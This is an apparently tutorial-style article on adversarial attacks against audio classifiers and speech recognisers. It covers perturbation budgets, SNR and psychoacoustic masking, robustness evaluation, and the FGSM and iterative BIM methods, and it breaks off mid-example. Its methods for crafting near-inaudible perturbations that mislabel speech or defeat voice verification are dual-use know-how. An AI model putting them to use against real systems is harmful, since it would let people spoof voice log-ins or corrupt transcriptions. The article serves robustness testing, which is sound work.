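# One-Step and Iterated Adversarial Attacks on Audio Classifiers: How Attack Strength Scales and How to Test Robustness

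## Audio classifiers and adversarial examples

An audio classifier is a program that gives a recording one label from a fixed list, such as a spoken word, a speaker's name or a musical instrument. Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable parameters that a training procedure sets from labelled recordings. An adversarial attack adds a signal, often too quiet for a listener to notice, to a recording so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Researchers developed most of the theory on images, but it also applies to sound because the network receives both images and recordings as lists of numbers, and an attacker can slightly change each number.

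### From a recording to class scores

A computer stores sound by measuring the signal from a microphone at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the full list of samples is the waveform. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a common format of 16,000 samples a second, each a signed 16-bit integer. One second of speech is then a list of 16,000 whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. Below, x stands for that list.

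Some networks read x directly. Others first convert it into a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and each moment. The conversion cuts x into short overlapping windows, fades each window out at its edges (an abrupt cut would create high frequencies that were never in the sound), and applies the discrete Fourier transform to each one. For a window of N samples the transform is

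X[k] = Σ x[n] cos(2πkn/N) − i Σ x[n] sin(2πkn/N), with both sums over n = 0, …, N − 1.

Each k stands for a wave that completes k cycles within the window. At a sample rate of s, that is a frequency of k·s/N hertz. The magnitude |X[k]| is large when the window contains a strong wave of that frequency, and these magnitudes form one column of the spectrogram. A larger N makes the window longer, which separates neighbouring frequencies more finely but blurs their timing by the same factor. Cheuk, Anderson and colleagues (2019) write this tradeoff as Δf·Δt = 1 in *nnAudio*.

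A mel spectrogram regroups the frequencies into bands that match how people hear pitch. One traditional formula for the mel scale, among several in use, is m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700). On this scale, the step from 100 to 200 Hz spans about 133 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz spans only about 24. Low frequencies therefore get many narrow bands, and high frequencies get a few wide ones. Each band is a weighted sum of neighbouring spectrogram values, so the regrouping is multiplication by a fixed matrix.

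In *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, Prinz and Flexer (2020) built and then attacked an instrument classifier with typical settings. It takes audio at 16,000 samples a second and splits it into windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), starting a new window every 512 samples. It sums each window's spectrum into 100 mel bands between 40 Hz and 8 kHz, converts these to decibels and normalises each band. A convolutional network then slides small grids of weights over the spectrogram, layer after layer, and pools the responses until 12 scores remain, one per instrument. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

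Networks that take the waveform as input do the same job without the fixed first step. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) used three large networks of this kind, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, which had already been trained on general speech. For each new task, they kept the large network fixed and trained only a weighting of its layers and a small linear classifier on top.

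An audio classifier's labels depend on its task. Spoken-command classifiers identify a keyword or the intent behind a short request. Speaker identification names the person talking. Speaker verification, which voice log-ins rely on, accepts or rejects a claimed identity. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes verification systems that turn a voice sample into an embedding, a list of numbers characteristic of the speaker, and accept the sample if its embedding is close enough to the one on file. Emotion classifiers infer emotion from how a sentence sounds. Environmental-sound classifiers distinguish sounds such as sirens and barking dogs, and music classifiers sort recordings by genre or instrument. The definitions below also apply to other time series, such as heart traces or motion-sensor output, because these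 are lists of measurements in order. But people don't listen to these signals, so "too quiet to notice" has to be defined differently for them.

### The loss and its gradient

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on a given clip. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 at p = 0.9 and about 2.3 at p = 0.1. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters (how much L would change if each parameter moved slightly) and shifts the parameters to reduce L.

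An attacker turns this around. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient g has one entry per sample, and for a small added signal δ

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where d is the number of samples. Any δ whose entries share the signs of g pushes the loss up, as long as the approximation holds. With tens of thousands of samples, very small changes can add up to a large one.

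To use gradients against a network that reads spectrograms, an attacker has to carry them back one stage further, to the waveform. In early 2018 people disagreed about whether this was practical. *Did you hear that?* (January 2018) attacked speech recognition with a search method that needs no gradients, because it treated the spectrogram stage as not differentiable. The same month, Carlini and Wagner showed that gradients could be computed from the final loss back through the speech-to-text network DeepSpeech and its mel-based preprocessing to the individual audio samples. They could alter any of their test recordings so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as any phrase they chose.

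Gradients can be computed through the conversion from waveform to log-mel spectrogram. The Fourier transform and the mel bands are weighted sums, so their derivatives are the weights. The magnitude and the logarithm have derivatives everywhere except at zero, which software can handle with a small floor value. The chain rule multiplies these derivatives together. Cheuk and colleagues later implemented the whole conversion as a network layer, with the cosines and sines as its weights, so gradients pass through it as they do through any other layer.

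An attacker could also change the spectrogram itself and convert the result back into sound. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) treats the conversion as straightforward, but Prinz and Flexer avoided it because neighbouring windows share samples and an edited spectrogram may not correspond to any real recording without awkward extra constraints. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried it on music. Their altered spectrograms cut the accuracy of a spectrogram classifier from 81.87% to 12.09%. Waveforms rebuilt from those spectrograms cut a separate waveform classifier's accuracy from 78.29% to 27.91%. The attack still worked after the conversion, but less well, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from rebuilding the sound and how much from moving to a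 different network.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition. An adversarial example for a clip x is an input x′ that the model misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of x, under a stated distance measure. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. For audio, the budget is often a minimum signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Most authors also require that the model classify the original x correctly, so that the error can be attributed to the perturbation.

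Quiet random noise reduces accuracy much less than equally quiet adversarial perturbations do. When Prinz and Flexer added white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 42 decibels, their classifier's accuracy fell from 0.835 to 0.79. Two attacks with perturbations about as quiet lowered it to between 0.02 and 0.20, depending on the settings. The test set had only 200 clips, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the small sample. Random testing is therefore a poor substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

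An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. In speech-to-text, only targeted attacks are much use, because an untargeted attack might cause only a spelling mistake. For a classifier, every wrong label is a full error, and most robustness tests use untargeted attacks.

They also differ in what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), separates three levels:

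- White-box: the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients.
- Black-box: the attacker can at most send in inputs and look at the outputs. Some methods estimate a gradient from many such queries. Others compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, which is a transfer attack.
- Gray-box: anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

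Few real attackers have white-box access, but evaluators assume it because they want to measure the worst case and because a defence that relies on secrecy tends not to last. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the reverse is not true.

### The attacker's problem and the upper bound

For one clip x with correct label y, an untargeted attacker wants to solve

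maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ of size at most ε,

where f is the whole classifier, spectrogram stage included. The loss stands in for what the attacker really wants, a wrong label, and it is an imperfect stand-in. With 12 classes, a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct label and a loss above ln 12 ≈ 2.48 guarantees a wrong one. Between those values it depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Attackers use the loss because it has a useful gradient, whereas the label changes in a jump.

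Robust accuracy is the share of test clips that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An undefended model can score very well on clean recordings and almost nothing under attack. Mousavi and colleagues measured both for an undefended Wav2Vec2 model, with perturbations 30 decibels quieter than the recording:

| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
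| Spoken keywords | 95.2 | 5.5 |
| Intent of a spoken request | 94.1 | 2.7 |
| Speaker identity | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Emotion (four classes) | 67.5 | 0.8 |

The true robust accuracy is the share of clips that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, including those no attack has tried. In general nobody can compute it, because a deep network's loss is a complicated function of tens of thousands of input values, and there are far too many possible perturbations to check one by one. An attack searches these perturbations and returns the best δ it finds. The loss at that δ can't exceed the maximum, so every attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

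Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 clips right, and 85 of those 90 have a harmful perturbation somewhere within the budget. The true robust accuracy is 5%, but an attack that finds only 40 of the 85 gives a measured robust accuracy of 50%. A successful attack proves that a clip is vulnerable, but the score counts a correctly classified clip as robust whenever the attack fails, whether the clip is safe or the search was poor.

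Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack reaches. They found large gaps in published defences for image classifiers. Using a stronger search on the same models, they reduced one defence's accuracy from 75% in its original evaluation to less than 10%, and another's from 75% to zero.

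The same effect appears in audio, on a smaller scale, when several attacks are run on one model. Mousavi and colleagues ran four attacks on their defended emotion classifier, which individually left robust accuracies of 32.1%, 34.7%, 44.3% and 45.8%. Counting a clip as robust only if it survived all four gave 29.6%, because even the strongest attack missed some clips that a weaker one broke. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends this clip-by-clip count for that reason. The 29.6% is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, but it is tighter than the bound from any single attack.

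Measured robustness is an upper bound only on worst-case robustness. Real attackers often know much less than a white-box evaluator, and the model may do better against them than the measured figure. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about language models, and it applies equally to audio.

### Budget and computation

An attacker can become stronger by using a larger ε or more computation. A larger ε tests whether the model withstands louder perturbations. More computation gives a better estimate of the model's robustness at the same ε. For example, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a single gradient, while projected gradient descent (PGD) may compute thousands, and both can use the same ε.

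The number of steps an attack needs varies widely between inputs. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended image classifier. On defended models, most successful attacks also succeeded early, but some images required thousands of steps, and those images can't be identified in advance.

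The definition of the attacker should not cap the number of steps, even though real attackers have limited time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence does not become more robust just because breaking it takes ten seconds per example instead of one. The evaluator should therefore fix ε and add computation until the measured accuracy stops falling. For their main model, Mousavi and colleagues held the perturbation limit at 30 decibels and confirmed that robust accuracy fell no further beyond 50 steps and two random starting points.

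## Measuring the size of a perturbation in sound

A perturbation budget needs a measure of size. The easiest measures to compute are simple sums over samples, but human hearing depends on frequency, timing and other sounds playing at the same time. Two perturbations of equal measured size can therefore sound very different, and a budget that looks strict under one measure can be loose under another.

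### The norms and the signal-to-noise ratio

Most software divides 16-bit samples by 32,768 so the waveform runs from −1 to 1, but some papers keep the integers. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognition, starts its attacks at a bound of 500, which is about 0.015 after scaling, and describes a change of that size as "fairly perceptible". All values below are on the −1 to 1 scale.

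For a perturbation δ with d samples, the usual measures are:

- L∞, the largest change to any one sample: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- L2, the square root of the total energy: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).
- L0, the number of samples that change at all.

An L0 limit restricts how many samples an attacker can change, but not how loud the changes are. A listener hears even one sample pushed to full scale as a click, so an L0 budget also needs a limit on the size of each change.

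The signal-to-noise ratio compares the perturbation with the recording:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) decibels.

Each 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, and 6 dB is about a factor of two. Rearranging the formula turns a required SNR of S decibels into a limit on the L2 size:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−S/20).

The right-hand side, which limits δ, is different for every clip. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) compute it at targets from 0 to 40 dB. Whenever a step of their attack takes δ over the limit, they scale all of δ down by a constant factor to meet it. At the end, they scale δ up to the limit and clip the waveform to the range from −1 to 1.

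*WaveGuard* also reports a decibel measure other than SNR. This measure, relative loudness, comes from Carlini and Wagner and compares the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording. A relative loudness of −31 dB is roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Suppose a clip peaks at 0.5 and has a root-mean-square level (the square root of its average squared sample) of 0.063. A perturbation that moves every sample by 0.002 then has a relative loudness of −48 dB and an SNR of 30 dB. Dropping the minus sign and comparing the two numbers would make the same perturbation look 18 dB quieter by relative loudness than by SNR.

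### One perturbation on three clips

Take one second of sound at 16,000 samples a second and move every sample up or down by 0.002. The L∞ size is 0.002, and the L2 size is 0.002 · √16,000 = 0.253. The SNR depends on how loud the clip is:

| Root-mean-square level of the clip | ‖x‖₂ | SNR when every sample moves by 0.002 | Change per sample that gives 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.26 | 14 dB | 0.0003 |
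| 0.063 | 7.97 | 30 dB | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 25.3 | 40 dB | 0.0063 |

A fixed ε therefore allows a much larger perturbation, relative to the recording, on quiet clips than on loud ones. The perturbation has a fifth of the recording's amplitude on the quietest clip here and a hundredth on the loudest. If a test set mixes such clips, its robust accuracy at ε = 0.002 depends partly on how close people stood to the microphone. Many classifiers also start by scaling every clip to the same volume, which amplifies a quiet clip and its perturbation together. The network then receives a perturbation twenty times larger for the quietest clip than for the loudest.

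*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) points out another problem with a fixed L2 limit, which is that the L2 size of a perturbation grows with the length of the clip. The same change of 0.002 per sample has an L2 size of 0.253 over one second and 0.8 over ten, so an L2 limit of 0.253 would be much stricter for the longer recording. The SNR does not have this problem, because the recording's own L2 size grows at the same rate.

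### Converting between L∞ and L2

If no sample in the 16,000-sample clip moves by more than 0.002, the L2 size of the perturbation is at most 0.002 · √16,000 = 0.253. So the set of perturbations with L2 size up to 0.253 (the L2 ball of that radius) contains the whole L∞ ball of radius 0.002, but it also contains perturbations that exceed the L∞ limit. For example, an attacker could change only 1% of the clip, moving the 160 samples in a single 10-millisecond burst by 0.02 each. Each of those changes is ten times the L∞ limit, but the L2 size is still 0.02 · √160 = 0.253.

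The two budgets correspond to the same SNR on this clip, but the L2 budget allows every perturbation the L∞ budget allows and many more. True robust accuracy therefore cannot be higher under the L2 budget than under the L∞ budget, although measured accuracy can be if the L2 attack searches poorly. The L2 ball would fit inside the L∞ ball only if its radius were reduced to 0.002, which corresponds to an SNR of 72 dB on the middle clip in the table.

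The input gradient g gives a rough estimate of how much more an L2 perturbation of radius ε√d can raise the loss than an L∞ perturbation of radius ε. As long as the loss rises in proportion to the change, the best L∞ perturbation raises it by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), and the best L2 perturbation raises it by ε√d · ‖g‖₂. These are equal if every entry of g has the same magnitude. If the entries are normally distributed around zero, the L2 perturbation raises the loss about 25% more. If the gradient is nonzero in only 1% of the samples, with equal magnitudes there, the L2 perturbation raises the loss ten times as much. The gap is therefore larger for a classifier that relies on a few brief moments in a clip than for one that uses the whole clip evenly.

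The choice of norm sometimes changes which model looks more robust. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, attacked several speech recognisers under the L2 and L∞ norms. The two rankings matched except for one model, which did better relative to the others against L∞ attacks than against L2 attacks.

To guarantee an SNR of S decibels with an L∞ limit, an experimenter can set ε for each clip to its root-mean-square level times 10^(−S/20). *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) does this at 27 dB. This limit is stricter than the SNR requirement alone because it also rules out short bursts. Published formulas need checking before use. Olivier and Raj (2021) give an L∞ limit based on ‖x‖₂ instead of the root-mean-square level, which makes it √d times too large if taken literally (126 times for a one-second clip). Their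 2022 paper puts the factor of 20 inside the logarithm.

### Budgets on spectrogram values

Some attacks change the spectrogram directly and state ε in its units, so ε has no fixed equivalent on the waveform. If the spectrogram is in decibels, adding 1 dB to a value multiplies the magnitude by 1.12, which changes the waveform much more in a loud band than in a quiet one. If the classifier then normalises each band, the unit also differs between bands.

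Spectrograms of this kind also discard phase, the position of each wave in its cycle. Multiplying every sample of a recording by −1 changes neither the spectrogram magnitudes nor how the recording sounds when played alone. The perturbation therefore has size zero under any budget on those magnitudes. On the waveform, however, δ = −2x and the SNR is −6 dB, which is worse than the 0 dB from adding noise as loud as the recording.

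Some altered spectrograms match no real waveform, which is why Prinz and Flexer avoided editing spectrograms. Koerich and colleagues cut music into five-second segments of 110,250 samples and turned each into a grid of 431 moments by 257 frequencies, or 110,767 magnitudes. Because the grid has more values than the waveform has samples, its values can't all vary independently. Only a tiny fraction of possible grids are spectrograms of real sounds, and an attacker who edits each magnitude separately will almost always produce a grid that isn't one. Software can still turn the edited grid into a waveform, but that waveform's spectrogram will differ from the one the attacker designed, so the perturbation that reaches a classifier as sound is no longer the one that met the budget.

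With 64 bands, a mel spectrogram of the same segment has only 27,584 values, so it could have come from many waveforms, and the original can't be recovered exactly. For ordinary spectrograms, Koerich and colleagues kept the original phases, and sound rebuilt from an unaltered spectrogram had an SNR above 90 dB. After the attacks, the average SNR was about 15 dB for the one-step attack and 20 dB for an iterated one. For mel spectrograms they had to estimate the phases, and even an unaltered clip had an SNR of only 8.7 dB after rebuilding. The attacked clips then scored 43 and 44 dB because they were compared with the noisy reconstruction rather than the original recording. The researchers call these figures misleading.

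### SNR and what listeners hear

Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, propose SNR as a more natural measure for audio than the Lp norms (the family that includes L2 and L∞). They show that a given SNR corresponds to an L2 limit, so an experimenter can control it directly and use it to compare perturbations made under different norms. SNR also makes good physical sense, because turning up the volume amplifies the recording and the perturbation equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. The perturbation's norm, however, grows with the volume and can exceed a fixed ε.

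A high SNR over a whole clip doesn't guarantee that the perturbation is inaudible. Suppose half of a clip is speech at a level of 0.089 and the other half is a pause with faint background noise at 0.001. The overall level is 0.063, so changing every sample by 0.002 gives an SNR of 30 dB. The SNR is 33 dB in the speech but −6 dB in the pause, where the perturbation is twice as strong as the background noise. Segmental SNR, which averages the decibel values of short stretches, gives 13.5 dB for this clip. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of speech-recognition attacks and defences, uses segmental SNR as a proxy for perceived quality, alongside listening tests.

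A rule of thumb in this literature sets 20 dB as the minimum for imperceptible noise. *SirenAttack* (2019) attributes it to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, a trade body for record companies, and Koerich and colleagues repeat it from that paper. Their own small test doesn't support it. Four listeners using ordinary desktop speakers heard a difference, on average, in every pair of original and attacked clips, mostly as slight background noise. Olivier and Raj (2022) treat 20 dB as acceptable noise and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible, and say both thresholds are approximate.

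Larger listening studies show that SNR only loosely matches perception. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers compare original and altered music. The rank correlation between SNR and the listeners' judgements was 0.18 when they rated the music and 0.26 when they chose the more similar of two versions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best existing measure they tried, which compares the internal representations of a music network, reached 0.44 on the second test. A model they trained on automatically generated pairs of original and altered clips reached 0.65.

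These correlations probably understate how well SNR works within one kind of perturbation. The music study included changes of pitch and speed, which alter the whole waveform and greatly lower the SNR even when the tune is easy to recognise. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), 30 listeners rated speech with added noise, added environmental sounds, or altered pitch and rhythm. Across all three, the correlation with perceived similarity was −0.31 for L2 size, −0.41 for L∞ size and 0.04 for SNR. For added noise alone, the correlation for L2 size was much stronger, at −0.77. Simple measures can therefore be useful for comparing one hiss with another, but they are poor for comparing a hiss with birdsong or a change of pitch.

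The scale-invariant SNR described in *SoundBreak* (2026) ignores changes in overall volume. It first finds the part of the altered recording that is just a louder or quieter copy of the original, and counts only the remainder as noise. Raising the volume by 1 dB gives an ordinary SNR of about 18 dB, but the scale-invariant version counts no noise. For speech, researchers often use PESQ, an algorithm that predicts listeners' quality ratings by comparing a recording with its original. In *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), which attacks a network that scores speech quality, fourteen people rated 80 samples each, and PESQ had a correlation of 0.90 with their ratings of individual samples. That makes PESQ a useful check on attacked speech, but it may not be as reliable for music or sirens.

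### Psychoacoustic masking

Attackers can also use a model of hearing to decide where to put the perturbation. A loud sound at one frequency makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This effect is called masking, and audio compression uses it to discard inaudible detail. From the original recording, the attacker computes a threshold of audibility for each moment and frequency, accounting for both masking and the quietest sound a person can hear in silence. The perturbation can then be stronger where the threshold is higher.

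Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared such an attack with one that kept the L2 size small. Both tried to make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence. Judged by SNR, the masked attack was much worse, at 7.1 dB against 22.7, so its perturbations had about six times the amplitude. (The paper's abstract speaks of an improved SNR, but its results table shows the opposite.) The 25 listeners preferred it anyway:

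| | Original | L2 attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average SNR | – | 22.7 dB | 7.1 dB |
| Judged clean | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Judged identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% |

Ranking these two attacks by SNR would get their order of audibility backwards. But the masked attack was still quite audible. When listeners heard it next to the original, they picked out the original 80% of the time, the same rate as for the L2 attack.

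Results were similar for attacks built to survive playback in a room. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners judged the attacked recordings different from the clean version 95% of the time when the attack didn't use a masking threshold and 71% of the time when it did.

An attack can also combine a masking threshold with an energy limit. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, attacked networks that remove noise from speech, trying to change the words in the cleaned-up output. At each step they multiplied the gradient by a mask that was near 1 where the perturbation lay well below the hearing threshold and 0 where it exceeded the threshold by more than a tolerance. They then scaled the perturbation back to a fixed L2 limit. On one network,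 cutting the tolerance from 40 dB to zero at the same L2 limit raised the word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence, from 0.23 to 1.34, which means the attack had essentially stopped working.

Surprisingly, the stricter setting didn't make the perturbation less audible by their measures. The attacked input's score on POLQA, a successor to PESQ where higher is better, fell from 2.96 at the loose setting to 2.58 at the strict one, and its SNR fell from 10.4 to 8.5 dB. This is possibly because the mask only limits further changes at frequencies where the perturbation is over the threshold and doesn't bring it back under, which makes the mask a weaker constraint than a true budget. Even a true budget would depend on assumptions about the listener and the playback volume, because the quietest audible sound is a physical sound pressure, which a digital file doesn't specify.

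### Filter-based budgets

Masking is meant to hide an added sound. An attacker can instead change the frequency balance of the existing sound, as a different microphone or room would. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) give the attacker one multiplier per mel band, applied throughout the clip. A multiplier of 1 leaves the band unchanged, and the budget limits every multiplier to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Their two classifiers use 128 and 64 bands, so the attacker controls only 128 or 64 numbers, compared with 16,000 for each second of waveform. Accuracy still fell sharply on environmental sounds, spoken commands and musical notes, even at small ε.

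Here ε is a proportion. If the bands hold magnitudes, ε = 0.1 lets the attacker raise or lower each band by a little under 1 dB. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can cut a band by 6 dB but boost it by only 3.5 dB. At ε = 1, the attacker can set every multiplier to zero and delete the recording, so results near that value provide little evidence about ordinary recording conditions.

A filter adds nothing where the recording is silent, which avoids the problem with pauses, but the filtered recording can still have a low SNR. Filtering a waveform with gains between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, without shifting any phases, guarantees an SNR of at least 20 log₁₀(1/ε), which is 20 dB at ε = 0.1 but only 6 dB at ε = 0.5. A recording with an SNR of 6 dB would count as very noisy by the 20 dB rule, but a listener might hear it as the same recording played through a cheaper loudspeaker.

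Dettmer and colleagues say their altered clips sound more natural than conventional adversarial examples. They published samples but ran no listening study, which they name as future work. They also suggest limiting the attack by SNR, or restricting it to filters that model particular devices and rooms. The present budget lets neighbouring bands move in opposite directions by the full ε, a jagged pattern that few real microphones would produce. Restricting the attack to realistic filters would address this problem.

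## How one-step and iterated attacks work

Within a fixed budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and takes one step. Iterated attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Both approximate the loss as linear, but FGSM applies that approximation across the whole budget, while an iterated attack applies it only over a single step.

### The fast gradient sign method

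For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the input gradient at the clean recording. An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries are. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately, by choosing δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|. The full perturbation is

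δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|),

or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method. It costs one pass forward through the network to get the loss and one pass backward to get the gradient.

The predicted rise in loss is a sum over all the samples, so it grows with the length of the input even though no single sample moves by more than ε. For one second of audio with 16,000 samples and a gradient of magnitude c at every sample, FGSM's predicted rise is 16,000εc. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most of the terms would cancel, and the sum would typically have a magnitude of about √16,000 · εc. FGSM's predicted rise is larger by a factor of √16,000, or about 126, although both perturbations have the same L∞ size, L2 size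 and SNR.

With ε = 0.002 and c = 0.1, FGSM should raise the loss by 3.2, and random signs should change it by about 0.025. For a clip that the classifier labels correctly with probability 0.9, the first change would cut that probability to about 0.04, and the second would move it by about two percentage points. The ratio of the first change to the second shrinks if the gradient entries differ in size. It is about 101 if the entries are normally distributed around zero, and about 13 if only 1% of the samples have a nonzero gradient.

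FGSM is exact when the classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model (logistic regression) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. They hypothesised that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train.

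Under an L2 budget, the entries of δ constrain one another, and the perturbation that most increases the linearized loss points along the gradient g: δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. This version suits a budget stated as an SNR. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and perturbs the input in the direction that lowers it.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The gradient at the clean recording gives the slope of the loss at that point only. If the attacker moves a distance t in the FGSM direction s = sign(g), a better approximation is

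L(x + ts) ≈ L(x) + t‖g‖₁ + ½t² sᵀHs,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each entry of the gradient changes as each sample moves. Doubling t doubles the linear gain but quadruples the curvature term. When sᵀHs is negative, the loss along this line rises, peaks and then falls, and a full step of ε can overshoot the peak.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation only if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. They measure how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the gradients are unrelated. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses a stricter measure,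 the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere within the budget.

The stricter measure matters because random points can make a network look more linear than it is in the direction of the attack. A network built from rectified linear units is piecewise linear, meaning its inputs fall into many regions and the scores within each region are exact weighted sums of the input values. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted these regions along straight lines from real inputs and found significantly more of them in the FGSM direction than in random directions. It presents this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. But crossing into a new region barely weakens FGSM if the slopes on either side are similar, so the count alone doesn't show how often the attack fails.

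Audio classifiers have another source of curvature, the logarithm in the spectrogram. Suppose a frequency has magnitude m and the perturbation adds 2m in phase with it. The linear approximation predicts a rise of 17.4 dB, but the magnitude only triples, which is a rise of 9.5 dB. In a pause, where m is tiny, even a very quiet perturbation can be several times m.

Image experiments show the approximation becoming less useful as the budget grows. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a standard image classifier with pixel values from 0 to 255. FGSM halved its accuracy even at the smallest budget they tried, ε = 2. Raising the budget to 32 changed the accuracy very little.

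A two-sample "recording" is enough to show what goes wrong. Let a and b be the changes to the two samples, in units of ε, so the budget lets each range from −1 to 1. Let the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest wrong score, be

m(a, b) = 0.6 − a − 0.2b + 1.2ab.

The classifier is correct while m is positive, so the attacker tries to lower it. At the clean point (0, 0), the margin is 0.6 and its slopes are −1 in a and −0.2 in b. Because both slopes are negative, FGSM raises both samples by the full budget, to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a margin of 0.6 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.6, but the true margin is still 0.6 because the last term adds 1.2, which cancels the predicted drop.

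A shorter step in the same direction lowers the margin, but not below zero. At (t, t) the margin is 0.6 − 1.2t + 1.2t², which reaches its minimum of 0.3 at t = 0.5. An evaluator who tried FGSM at every step size would conclude that this clip is robust. But at (1, −1), which is also within the budget, the margin is −1.4. FGSM misses this point because it chooses the wrong sign for b. The slope in b is −0.2 + 1.2a, which turns positive once a exceeds 1/6, but FGSM computes the gradient only at the starting point, where the slope is still negative.

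### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy, the basic iterative method (BIM), repeats FGSM with a small step size α. For a waveform, the algorithm is:

1. Start from the clean recording, x⁰ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵗ.
3. Move every sample by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip sample i to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and also to the valid audio range from −1 to 1.
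5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken k steps.

The clipping in step 4 is measured from the original recording, not from the previous step, so no sample ends more than ε from its original value, however many steps the attack takes. The software should keep the waveform in floating-point numbers until the end. One unit of 16-bit audio is about 0.00003, and rounding after every step would erase any step smaller than half a unit.

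With α = 0.25, BIM solves the example that defeated FGSM:

| Step | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
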